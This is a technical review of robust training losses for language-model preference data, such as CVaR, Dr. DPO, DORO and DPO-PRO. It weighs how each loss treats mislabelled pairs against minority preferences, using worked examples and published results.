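The value of w is 0.2/α for the CVaR ball, 0.2 + ρ for total variation, and 0.2 + 0.4√(2ρ) for chi-square. For KL tilting, the earlier formula for reversed labels gives a margin of half of log 4 at τ = 1. Focal loss has no adversary, and its minimum has to be found numerically. The last two columns give the ordinary pair loss at each margin.

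| Loss | Weight on the B labels | Margin for A | Pair loss on an A label | Pair loss on a B label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| KL tilting, τ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | no fixed weight | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
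| CVaR, α = 0.4 or below | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Reversed tilting moves the margin in the opposite direction, to 2.77 at τ = 2. Taking the worst case over prompts alone returns the margin to 1.39, because it averages over the labels first.

The coverage guarantee also fails to distinguish mislabelled pairs from minority pairs. If 20 of 100 pairs are mislabelled, they form a subpopulation, so CVaR at α = 0.2 protects them exactly as it would protect 20 pairs that record a real minority preference.

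### Is a margin of zero fair?

Under real disagreement, a margin of zero seems like a fair compromise because it gives both sides the same loss, but it changes the language model's answers more than the table suggests. The DPO formula for the best language model multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by e^(m/β). If the reference model gives both answers the same probability and β is 0.1, a margin of 1.39 makes A about a million times as likely as B, and even the margin of 0.41 under CVaR at α = 0.5 makes A 58 times as likely. People who prefer B would get it less than 2% of the time under every row of the table except the last. The intermediate losses therefore lower the minority's loss considerably but barely change the answers it receives.

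A margin of zero would give everyone their preferred answer half of the time, while always answering A would satisfy 80% of people. Whether the equal split is worth the lower average satisfaction depends on what the two answers are, but finding out which kind of user is asking would be better than either. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions one practical policy, having the model ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, which can't be represented by a score for A and a score for B.

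If the twenty labels are errors, all hundred people prefer A. The model still learns to be indifferent, which helps none of them, even though eighty of the labels are correct.

### Assuming an error rate

A developer who knows how often labels are reversed can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the correction for DPO. With a flip rate ε, it replaces each pair loss by

[(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε).

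For the hundred labels, the best margin becomes log((0.8 − ε)/(0.2 − ε)). It is 1.39 with no errors, 1.61 at ε = 0.05 and 1.95 at ε = 0.1, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 0.2. The guide suggests that real error rates mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.2, so the best margin for this comparison could be anything from 1.61 upwards.

The labels fit every one of these assumptions equally well. An 80/20 split also results if 87.5% of people prefer A and 10% of labels are wrong. It even results if everybody prefers B and 80% of labels are wrong, and only the assumption that annotators are usually right rules out this last case.

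*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes, more realistically, that the chance of a flip depends on the pair, and estimates it with a neural network. In principle this makes the ambiguity worse, because the preference and the flip rate can now both vary from pair to pair while the data record only their combined effect. The two can be separated only through limits on what the network can represent.

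### Asking again, and keeping names

If 80 of a hundred annotators prefer one response and 20 prefer the other, collecting labels from new people doesn't help distinguish real disagreement from independent errors, because two randomly chosen annotators agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% in both cases.

Asking the same person twice helps distinguish a minority preference from a labelling error. A dissenter who really prefers B should choose B again, while someone who misclicked will probably choose A. If preferences are stable, repeat answers always agree when the disagreement is real, and agree 68% of the time when it comes from errors.

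*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the assumption that preferences are stable. Fifty people compared pairs of answers online, in twenty trials each. On four of those trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. In 91% of these 200 cases, the written justification contained no objection. This doesn't show that the original labels were wrong, and some participants later said they had noticed a swap. But a label may record a preference so weak that the same person would reverse it an hour later, and such a label is neither a misclick nor a minority view.

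If a developer knows who labelled each pair, they can check whether each annotator's choices are consistent across prompts. People who like short answers will choose them repeatedly, whereas occasional slips should show no consistent preference. A careless annotator can also be recognized, because their choices are unrelated to anything in the answers.

Disagreement between groups of annotators can come from chance errors as well as from different preferences. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. On 2,885 of them, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. If everyone preferred the same answer and 20% of labels were independent errors, two unanimous pairs of annotators would still choose opposite winners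 11% of the time, ignoring ties. The 9.2% figure is therefore good evidence that labels depend on who happens to give them, but weaker evidence that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Following individual annotators over many comparisons would be a better test, but it is possible only if the dataset keeps their identities, as Jha recommends.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used a mouse-tracking interface to record how annotators read, in an attempt to separate differing opinions from low confidence and careless work. In its data, reading less of an answer was not associated with more disagreement, so skimming is apparently not a reliable sign of a wrong label.

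### Similar prompts

Pair nine comes from a rare kind of prompt. If the dataset contains a few dozen similar pairs whose labels favour the same kind of response, pair nine is consistent with them even though the model gets it wrong. Pair ten's label contradicts those of similar pairs. When nobody has kept the annotators' names, this difference is probably the most useful clue for telling a minority pair from a mislabelled one.

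Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a training method on this idea in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. The method scores individual answers instead of pairs. It matches labelled answers to the model's predictions, and the penalty for each match is the distance between the two texts (measured on embeddings from a fixed language model) plus the gap between label and prediction. It matches only a fraction κ of the data and ignores the rest, which would have the highest penalties. A label that disagrees with the model's scores for similar answers has a high penalty, so the method ignores it.

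On the hundred labels, this would tend to drop the twenty B labels in both cases. Using similar prompts can therefore protect a minority that asks different questions from the majority, but not one that asks the same questions and wants different answers. Pan and colleagues' theorem covers only the data the method keeps, so it guarantees nothing for people whose labels the method discards. In their illustration, the best κ is near the share of correct labels, so choosing it well depends on the error rate, which is unknown.

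### The loss during training

Wrong labels might also be detectable during training, if the model keeps giving them low probability while it learns other hard examples. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) tracks the probability the model gives to each example's recorded label after every pass over the data. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. Examples with low confidence and low variability are called "hard-to-learn", and many of them turned out to have wrong labels.

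Researchers tested the idea by reversing 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles, and retraining the model. A simple classifier that saw only the model's confidence in each label perfectly separated reversed examples from ordinary ones. However, they had reversed only examples the model found easy, where a wrong label is most obvious.

They then ran the classifier on the original data and re-examined a sample by hand. Of the WinoGrande examples that it flagged, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of those it didn't flag. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. The method finds doubtful labels well, but these figures don't separate mislabelled examples from ambiguous ones, which is the distinction that matters here. Low confidence on SNLI also tended to go with disagreement between human annotators.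 Training on only the hardest-to-learn third of WinoGrande gave 87.2% accuracy on a separate puzzle set, compared with 85.6% for a random third, so discarding hard examples can remove useful training data.

A reward model trained for a single pass gives only one such probability per pair, so there is nothing to average. Confidence would then rank the pairs exactly as the loss does, and the most suspicious pairs would be the ones that CVaR weights most. A developer would need several passes, or scores from several checkpoints, to get any information beyond the loss itself. The same applies to the area under the margin, a related method that for preference pairs would average m over training.

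Newer work on preference data mostly uses an outside judgement of the answers instead. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer with a language model judge, a reward model or its similarity to a GPT-4o reference answer, and flags prompts whose labels and scores correlate poorly. In one clear error it found, the prompt asked who sings a song in a film, and the correct short answer got a lower rating than an answer naming the wrong singer.

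The correlation measure is a poor detector of reversed labels, though, because it is the cosine similarity of the two lists of scores, computed without subtracting their means. If two answers have ratings of 4 and 3 and outside scores of 0.6 and 0.8, the order is reversed but the similarity is still 0.96. Lee and colleagues trained on the 1% of prompts with the lowest similarity. Replacing the labels with the outside scores raised the win rate on MT-Bench from 25.6% to 28.8% with DPO, but lowered it from 30.9% to 28.1% with SimPO.

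*RLTHF* (2025) went further and reversed every label that its model disagreed with, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. DPO on the altered labels beat DPO on the originals. The reversals probably removed more mistakes than they added, but they would also have switched all twenty dissenting labels in the example to answer A, and a win rate against a baseline wouldn't reveal that. Outside judges may also be biased. All three language model judges that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

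### How many labels are disputed, and how many are wrong

Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. Zhang and colleagues found such disagreement on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases with only ties and slight preferences. In HH-RLHF, according to Wu, the dataset's researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time, about the rate expected if people split 75 to 25 on every comparison. Wu's fifty participants agreed with the recorded labels on only 56.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

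Labelling errors are much harder to count. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of the disputed pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors contributed to 14% and 24%, or between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. But these errors are mistakes in the answers, such as false statements, that some annotators missed or cared about less. The widely repeated claim that fewer than a quarter of disputes come from annotation error wrongly treats them as wrong labels.

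Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a model finds implausible, on five datasets.

| Dataset | Labels from | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two large figures almost certainly overstate the errors. The HH-RLHF count covers 321,600 samples, twice the 160,800 training pairs in that dataset, so Cleanlab apparently had to judge each answer alone as chosen or rejected. Whether an answer was chosen depends on the answer it was compared with, so a correct label can look implausible when the answer is judged alone.

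Some labels are indisputably wrong. Wu recounts a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. A developer can also safely discard labels that contradict themselves, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does when an answer's quality rating conflicts with the recorded preference. Neither kind of check would show whether the twenty B labels are errors.

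### Reversing labels on purpose

Since nobody knows the true error rate, researchers add errors and measure the effect. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters with the ordinary pair loss. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards one half.

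Both results can be seen in the hundred labels. Reversing 30% of them at random turns the 80/20 split into 62/38, and the best margin under the average loss falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The model is less sure but still ranks A first. Under this loss, random flips can't change the ranking in any comparison until the flip rate reaches one half. CVaR at α = 0.5 lacks this tolerance, and its best margin falls from 0.41 with the original labels to zero after the flips.

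*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) gives a related regret bound for CVaR of a reinforcement learner's returns. The term for reversed labels grows as 1/α and the term for ordinary sampling noise only as 1/√α, so going from α = 1 to α = 0.1 multiplies the first by ten and the second by about three. These factors don't carry over directly to losses over preference pairs, because the tail in that paper consists of bad outcomes rather than badly ranked pairs.

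Accuracy also doesn't reflect some of the damage that reversed labels do to a model trained on the plain loss. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels reversed. At 10%, the smaller model (DeBERTa, 86 million parameters) lost only 0.9 points of accuracy but ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Its average margin halved at about 16% reversed labels, and that of Gemma-2-2B at about 33%. The noisier models also relied more on length, with the correlation between an answer's length and its score rising from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30%.

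Wu then used the models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half of the labels were reversed, the model trained on the original labels scored the corrupted model's picks no higher than random ones, while the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Reversing half of the labels is the extreme case because it leaves no information in them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a milder test, which replaced half of the HelpSteer2 labels with random ones, some of which are correct by chance. This lowered a reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 0.843 to 0.757.

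DPO seems to be more fragile. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and found that reversing 10% or 30% of the pairs slowed learning and lowered the reward reached after one pass through the data. With 40% reversed, changing β didn't recover the lost reward.

### Random errors and errors on close pairs

Real annotators presumably make most of their mistakes when the two answers are about equally good. Wu tested this by reversing 30% of the labels in three ways. The table gives the share of test pairs that the DeBERTa model then ranked differently.

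| Labels reversed | Rankings changed |
|---|---|
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs (highest margins) | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs (lowest margins) | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Errors on close pairs did almost as much harm as training on pure noise, and Gemma showed a similar pattern. Wu explains this by saying that close pairs drive most of the learning, which seems inconsistent with the pair loss. Reversing a pair with a margin of 3 gives it a gradient factor of 0.95 in the wrong direction, compared with 0.57 for a margin of 0.3, so reversing clear pairs should do more damage. The result also seems to conflict with *RLTHF*. If "lowest margin" includes negative margins, Wu mostly reversed labels that the model already disagreed with, which is roughly what *RLTHF* did with good results. Chance is unlikely to explain the result, given several training runs on two architectures,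 but the experiment needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

Labelling errors concentrated on one kind of comparison can make more than half of its labels wrong and reverse its ranking, even when the error rate over the whole dataset is low.

With a robust loss, the effect of a label error also depends on the pair's margin. Reversing the label of a pair with a margin of 3 raises its loss from 0.05 to 3.05, and KL tilting at τ = 1 then gives it about 20 times as much weight relative to the other pairs. Reversing a pair with a margin of 0.3 raises its loss from 0.55 to 0.85 and its relative weight by about a third. Careless clicks can fall on any pair, including those with large margins, so they are the worst kind of error for a robust loss and also the easiest to find. Errors of judgement on close pairs gain little extra weight, but a detector based on the loss will rarely catch them.

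## Losses that give the hardest pairs less weight

If a high loss usually means a wrong label, it makes sense to give hard pairs less weight. Dr. DPO does this gradually, by reversing the sign in the exponent of the tilting formula. DORO drops the few hardest pairs and gives more weight to the hardest of the rest. Both methods come from papers on distributional robustness. They tolerate errors better, but they protect pairs like pair nine less.

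### A best case described as a worst case

Wu and colleagues proposed Dr. DPO ("distributionally robustifying DPO") in the paper in which they measured the harm that reversed labels do to DPO. They say that it optimizes against "worst-case pairwise scenarios". The formula, however, picks the weights in a KL ball that make

Σ q_i log σ(m_i)

as large as possible. Since log σ(m) is the pair loss with a minus sign, these are the weights with the lowest loss in the ball. The weights and the model then move in the same direction, and there is no adversary.

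To find the weights, replace the radius with a penalty β' and minimize Σ q_i ℓ_i + β' × KL(q, equal weights). At the minimum, ℓ_i + β' log(n q_i) is the same for every pair, so

q_i = e^(−ℓ_i/β') / Σ e^(−ℓ_j/β').

Substituting these weights gives the Dr. DPO loss, −β' log(mean of e^(−ℓ_i/β')), which is the KL-tilted loss with τ replaced by −β'. A large β' recovers ordinary DPO, and as β' falls towards zero, all the weight goes to the easiest pair. Implementing it takes one extra line of code after the pair losses are computed.

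| Loss on the ten-pair batch | Weight of pair 9 | Weight of pair 10 | Push from pair 9 | Push from pair 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.100 | 0.100 | 24% | 29% |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 2 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 20% | 16% |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 1 | 0.039 | 0.017 | 14% | 7% |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 6% | 1% |

The reversed label on pair ten loses most of its influence, and the correct label on pair nine loses a good deal too.

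Wu and colleagues give a worked example in which the harder pair also gets less weight. The two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, the second because its label is reversed. At β' = 0.1, their weights relative to an equal share are about 2 and 0. Wu and colleagues call this "a worst-case distribution", although it nearly ignores the pair with the higher loss.

The sign also matters for the claimed theorem that the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under an ideal distribution inside the ball. The proof bounds the log-likelihood from above but then drops a minus sign. With the sign restored, it bounds the loss from below, so a low Dr. DPO loss does not guarantee a low loss on an unrecorded subpopulation. Later papers have repeated the original description. For example, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lists Dr. DPO as a method that bounds a worst-case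 risk.

### At β' = 1, a bounded loss

Since e^(−ℓ) = σ(m), the Dr. DPO loss at β' = 1 is

−log(mean of σ(m_i)) = −log(1 − mean of σ(−m_i)).

Minimizing it is the same as minimizing the mean of σ(−m), the sigmoid loss, which is 0.307 on the ten-pair batch. Each pair contributes at most 1 to the sum, whereas the ordinary pair loss at a margin of −10 is about 10.

The push on a margin is proportional to σ(m)σ(−m), which is largest at a margin of 0 and falls off equally on both sides. Pair ten, at −2, gets the same push as pairs three and four, at +2. A pair at −6 gets 0.0025, compared with 0.998 under the ordinary loss, so the model learns little from pairs it gets confidently wrong.

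The sigmoid loss has a very useful property when labels flip at random. Because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, a flip rate of ε turns the expected loss of a pair into

(1 − ε)σ(−m) + εσ(m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−m).

Flipped preference labels add a constant to the expected loss and scale down the rest, so the best model is the same at any flip rate below one half. Neither the average loss nor CVaR has this property.

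The same property works against a minority that disagrees with the majority. With eighty labels for answer A and twenty for B, the sigmoid loss is 0.8 − 0.6σ(m), where m is the margin for A. This loss falls as m grows, so the margin grows without limit. At β' = 2 the best margin is finite, but the loss on a B label rises to 2.83. At β' = 0.5, which Wu and colleagues suggest as a cautious setting, training pushes the margin further towards B if it ever falls below −1.39. DPO starts every margin at 0, which is above that threshold, but a reward model that continues from an earlier version may start below it.

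For the people who chose B, the unlimited margin changes little in practice, because ordinary DPO already gives them A almost every time. Groups whose prompts differ from everyone else's lose more, because only their pairs contain information about how to answer those prompts.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) lists Dr. DPO among the DPO variants in which an extreme outlier's influence never falls to zero. That is hard to reconcile with the push above, which falls to zero when the other pairs in the batch have ordinary margins. In a batch of one, though, the weight is always 1, so Dr. DPO is identical to DPO.

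### Results on human dialogues

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues. They trained for one epoch with β = 0.1 and β' = 1, and randomly flipped between 0% and 40% of the training labels. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model's implied reward is higher for the preferred answer. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer. The table also includes rDPO, which corrects the DPO loss for an assumed flip rate.

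| Labels reversed | DPO accuracy | rDPO accuracy | Dr. DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | Dr. DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63 | 64.37 | 66.22 | 54.36 | 56.67 |
| 10% | 62.27 | 62.72 | 65.38 | | |
| 20% | 61.28 | 62.53 | 64.19 | | |
| 30% | 58.54 | 60.56 | 62.65 | | |
| 40% | 55.23 | 57.11 | 58.83 | 49.00 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy at every flip rate, 2.6 to 4.1 points above DPO. But it also loses 7.4 points between 0% and 40% flips, almost as much as DPO's 8.4. If the gain came mainly from ignoring the added flips, the gap should widen much more than it does. Accuracy may still fall because, by the sigmoid calculation, only a fifth of the useful signal remains at a 40% flip rate, and one epoch may be too short to make up for the weaker signal.

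Wu and colleagues attribute the gain at 0% to errors already present in the dataset. That may be right, because people often disagree about HH pairs, but the gain would also appear if the reweighting suited a short DPO run better.

Dr. DPO has a higher win rate with 40% of its labels reversed (61.65) than with none (56.67), even though random reversals can't add information about what people prefer and the method's accuracy fell. At a temperature of 0.7, its win rate also rose with the reversals, from 53.62 to 56.71, while DPO's barely changed (48.30 and 48.49). The reversals may have limited overtraining, or the increases could be chance. Both comparisons presumably use the same trained models, so the second does little to rule out chance. Either way, Dr. DPO's 12.65-point advantage at 40% is poor evidence of how well it resists noise.

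Tuning could explain the smaller advantage at 0%. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues replaced the KL divergence between the language model and its reference with other divergences and tuned β for each. One of these DPO variants reached a win rate of 58.45, higher than Dr. DPO's 56.67.

Other tests also favoured Dr. DPO. On Llama-2-13B it won 63.67% of comparisons, against 59.05% for DPO, and on Reddit summaries its win rate was 17 to 25 points higher at most sampling temperatures. With 15% of the tokens masked, its accuracy was 56.10, against 54.39 for DPO. The margins don't seem to have grown excessively in one epoch, since with 40% of labels reversed, the KL divergence from the reference model was 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for DPO.

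KLDPO, which gives hard pairs more weight, also beat ordinary DPO, but mostly on labels from a reward model, while the HH labels came from people.

### Trimming before upweighting

Dr. DPO drops the worst-case objective. *DORO* (distributional and outlier robust optimization), by Zhai and colleagues, keeps it but first removes pairs suspected of being outliers.

Zhai and colleagues began with an experiment on COMPAS, a dataset of 5,049 defendants used to predict reoffending. CVaR and chi-square training gave lower and more erratic test accuracy than training on the average loss. They then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under a model trained on the average loss, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, training on either robust loss was stable. When they reversed 20% of the remaining labels, training on the average loss was barely affected,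 but training on either robust loss gave much worse results. This is good evidence that outliers cause the instability, although the 1,000 deleted examples probably included people who were merely hard to predict.

DORO does the removal inside each training step:

```
loss = pair losses of the batch, sorted from highest to lowest
drop the first floor(eps * n) losses
q = weights(remaining losses)        # CVaR or chi-square, as before
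take a gradient step on sum(q * remaining losses)
```

The filter assumes that a share ε of the training data could be anything and the rest is clean. It takes the lowest worst-case loss over all the datasets that could remain after removing a share ε of the data, which means removing the hardest examples. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes this kind of filter as an "optimistic" layer on top of the robust loss.

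On the ten-pair batch with ε = 0.1, the rule drops pair ten. CVaR at α = 0.2 then covers 1.8 of the remaining nine pairs, giving pair nine a weight of 0.556 and pair eight a weight of 0.444. The loss is 0.940, and pair nine supplies 71% of the push. This is the best result of any loss so far on this batch.

That outcome depends on pair ten having the higher loss. If pair nine had a margin of −2 and pair ten a margin of −1, the rule would discard pair nine, which is correctly labelled, and pair ten, whose label is reversed, would supply 71% of the push. Plain CVaR would at least split the weight between them.

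The number of wrong labels per batch also varies. If 10% of labels are wrong and the rule drops one pair from each batch of ten, about 35% of batches contain no wrong label and lose a correct pair. Another 26% contain at least two wrong labels, so at least one remains. When ε is small, the rule may drop no pairs. At ε = 0.01, it drops floor(0.16) = 0 pairs from a batch of 16 and one from a batch of 128. For a reward model trained with 16 pairs per GPU, trimming has no effect for any ε below 1/16 unless the GPUs first share their losses.

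### The sum of ranked range

Trimming at the top and ignoring the easy pairs at the bottom leaves a band of ranked losses. Hu, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning*, extend a loss from *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range* (2020) that uses such a band directly. It skips the j largest losses and adds up the rest as far as the k-th largest:

sum of ranked range = (sum of the k largest) − (sum of the j largest).

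With j = 1 and k = 3, the batch gives 3.914 − 2.127 = 1.787, an average of 0.894 over pairs nine and eight. Setting j = 0 gives the average top-k loss, which is CVaR, and setting k = n gives the average of the losses left after trimming the j largest.

Like CVaR, each of the two sums can be written with a threshold. At the best thresholds, a pair whose loss is below the lower threshold contributes nothing, and a pair whose loss is above the upper threshold contributes a constant. Neither kind of pair has any gradient, so the model trains only on pairs whose margins lie between two cut-offs.

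Each sum is convex in the parameters of a linear model, but their difference isn't. Hu, Ying and colleagues therefore hold the gradient of the j largest losses fixed, solve the remaining convex problem, update the gradient and repeat. They say that the loss completely removes the influence of outliers if the share of outliers is known, and propose choosing j and k on a clean validation set if it isn't. Few preference datasets have the repeated judgements needed to build such a set.

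### What trimming can guarantee

The guarantee for DORO bounds the gap between the trained model and the best possible one on the clean data. If the fourth moment of the clean losses is bounded, the gap is at most of order ε^(3/4) in CVaR and ε^(1/4) in the chi-square worst case, where ε is the share of bad labels. Cutting ε by a factor of 16 therefore cuts the first bound by a factor of 8 but the second only by half. More data doesn't help, because the share of wrong preference labels doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes.

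Zhai and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in general, using a version of the problem with pairs nine and ten. Suppose one model has a loss of 2 on a tenth of the data and 0 elsewhere, and a second model has a loss of 0.5 everywhere. If the tenth is a real subpopulation, the second model is better, because CVaR at α = 0.2 is 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. If the tenth consists of errors, the first model is better, because its loss on the clean data is 0 and the second model's is 0.5. The training data are the same in both cases, so any rule for choosing between the models picks one that is worse by 0.5 in one of the cases.

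A second theorem covers unrecorded groups. For a group that makes up at least a share α of the clean data, the mean loss is at most the larger of

3 × (trimmed CVaR) and (3s/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where s bounds the root mean square loss. With α = 0.2, ε = 0.01 and s = 0.82, the value for the ten-pair batch, the second term is 1.24. A model that scores every answer the same has a loss of 0.693, so the theorem promises little even with 1% of the data removed. At ε = 0.1 the term is 4.1.

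These results concern the exact minimum of the trimmed loss, and nobody has shown that the batch procedure reaches it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes DORO for this gap and reports that DORO's filter can fail even when the task is only to estimate a mean. A filter based on the current model's losses can mistakenly drop a rare pair early in training. The model then doesn't learn that pair, so its loss stays high and the filter drops it again.

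### Experiments and the choice of ε

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, on classifying hair colour in CelebA photographs, and on detecting toxic comments in CivilComments, a set of about 269,000 online comments. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. COMPAS has 4 recorded groups, and the other two datasets have 16 each.

| Loss | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
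| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR after trimming | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square after trimming | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Trimming helped both losses on all three datasets. On CelebA, it also raised the average accuracy of CVaR from 82.8 to 92.9 and made the accuracy vary less between epochs.

Zhai and colleagues trained without group labels but used them to choose models. For every method, they kept the checkpoint and settings with the best worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. When they repeated the CelebA test and chose the checkpoint by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 45.8 for the average loss, 39.3 for CVaR, 45.4 for trimmed CVaR and 22.1 for trimmed chi-square. Choosing by the lowest CVaR or trimmed CVaR didn't help, and the average loss came first under all three rules. They call model selection without group labels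 an open problem. These results are more relevant to a reward model whose groups nobody has recorded, and they show no benefit from upweighting or trimming over the average loss.

The best ε also ranged from 0.005 on CelebA to 0.2 on COMPAS. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose with ε and then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that the best value is close to the real share of bad labels. Half a percent of CelebA is about 814 photographs, and the smallest group, blond men, has 1,387. If that group had the highest losses throughout, the filter would discard more than half of it.

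The margin is much smaller for preference data. If between 5% and 20% of labels are wrong, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests, ε has to be at least that large for the guarantee to apply. Trimming could then remove every pair from a dialect that supplies 5% of the data and that the reward model mostly gets wrong.

### Which mistake to risk

Lowering the weight of high-loss pairs protects the model from wrong labels but makes it slower to learn about groups it serves badly. Upweighting those pairs has the opposite effects. Trimming first and then upweighting gives both benefits only when the mislabeled pairs have higher losses than the minority pairs, as they do in the ten-pair batch.

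The argument for giving the hardest pairs less weight comes from results of training reward models. On Unified-Feedback, the radii that would protect a group making up 20% of the pairs ruined most training runs, so that protection wasn't available anyway.

Supporters of upweighting can answer that random flips are the easiest test for a bounded loss. Real errors cluster on particular kinds of comparison, so the calculation that assumes a constant flip rate no longer holds. Dr. DPO's results are also averages over all test pairs, and they could look just as good if the method did badly on a small group. If the labels are bad, relabelling a few hundred pairs fixes them, while ignoring the hardest pairs hides neglected groups along with the errors.

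Some newer methods choose how to treat each pair individually. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ROPO learns which pairs to discard within a fixed budget, while the paper's own method leaves most pairs at a weight of exactly 1 and can reverse a label. In online learning, Ni and Lai set each comparison's weight before its label arrives, so a flipped label can't affect that weight, whereas it does under CVaR or Dr. DPO. But they reduce the weight of comparisons whose features are unlike earlier ones, which would often include the first questions from a new group.

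Whether to raise or lower the weight of a set of similar hard pairs depends mostly on how many of their labels are correct. If more than half are, extra weight moves the model towards the better answers. Before choosing a loss, a developer can estimate this share by having someone reread about a hundred of the highest-loss pairs, grouped by kind of prompt. The grouping matters because a set with 60% wrong labels can still contain one kind of question on which nearly every label is correct.

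## Worst cases over the label alone or the prompt alone

The balls described so far let the adversary move weight between whole pairs, so a rare prompt and a wrong label can gain extra weight in the same way. A developer can instead let the adversary change only the labels. Every pair then keeps its weight of 1/n, and the adversary alters the probability that each recorded preference is right. If the adversary can reweight only prompts, label errors average out over similar prompts before it chooses the weights.

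### A soft label and an interval around it

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that uncertainty about prompts and answers shrinks as data accumulate, while careless labels, biased judges and real disagreement persist. Their version of DPO, DPO-PRO, therefore lets the adversary change only the preferences.

DPO-PRO needs a soft label q for each pair, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B. A developer can estimate it by averaging several annotators' votes, by putting the same question to a language model judge repeatedly, or by converting a reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. The adversary may replace q with any probability p that satisfies

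(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

The left side is the chi-square divergence between the two preference distributions, without the factor of ½, so ρ = 0.1 here equals 0.05 under the definition with it. For a margin m in favour of A, the expected loss p log(1 + e^(−m)) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^m) is a straight line in p. The worst p is therefore at one end of the interval,

p = q ± √(ρ q(1 − q)),

or at 0 or 1 if that end lies outside the possible range. The adversary lowers p when the model favours A and raises it when the model favours B.

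Since log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^(−m)) = m, moving a probability of c from one label to the other changes the loss by c times the margin. Away from 0 and 1, the robust loss is then

ordinary loss at q + √(ρ q(1 − q)) × |m|.

The second term penalizes confidence, and it does so most strongly when opinion is evenly split. At ρ = 0.1, its coefficient is 0.158 at q = 0.5 and 0.095 at q = 0.9, and it goes to zero as q approaches 0 or 1.

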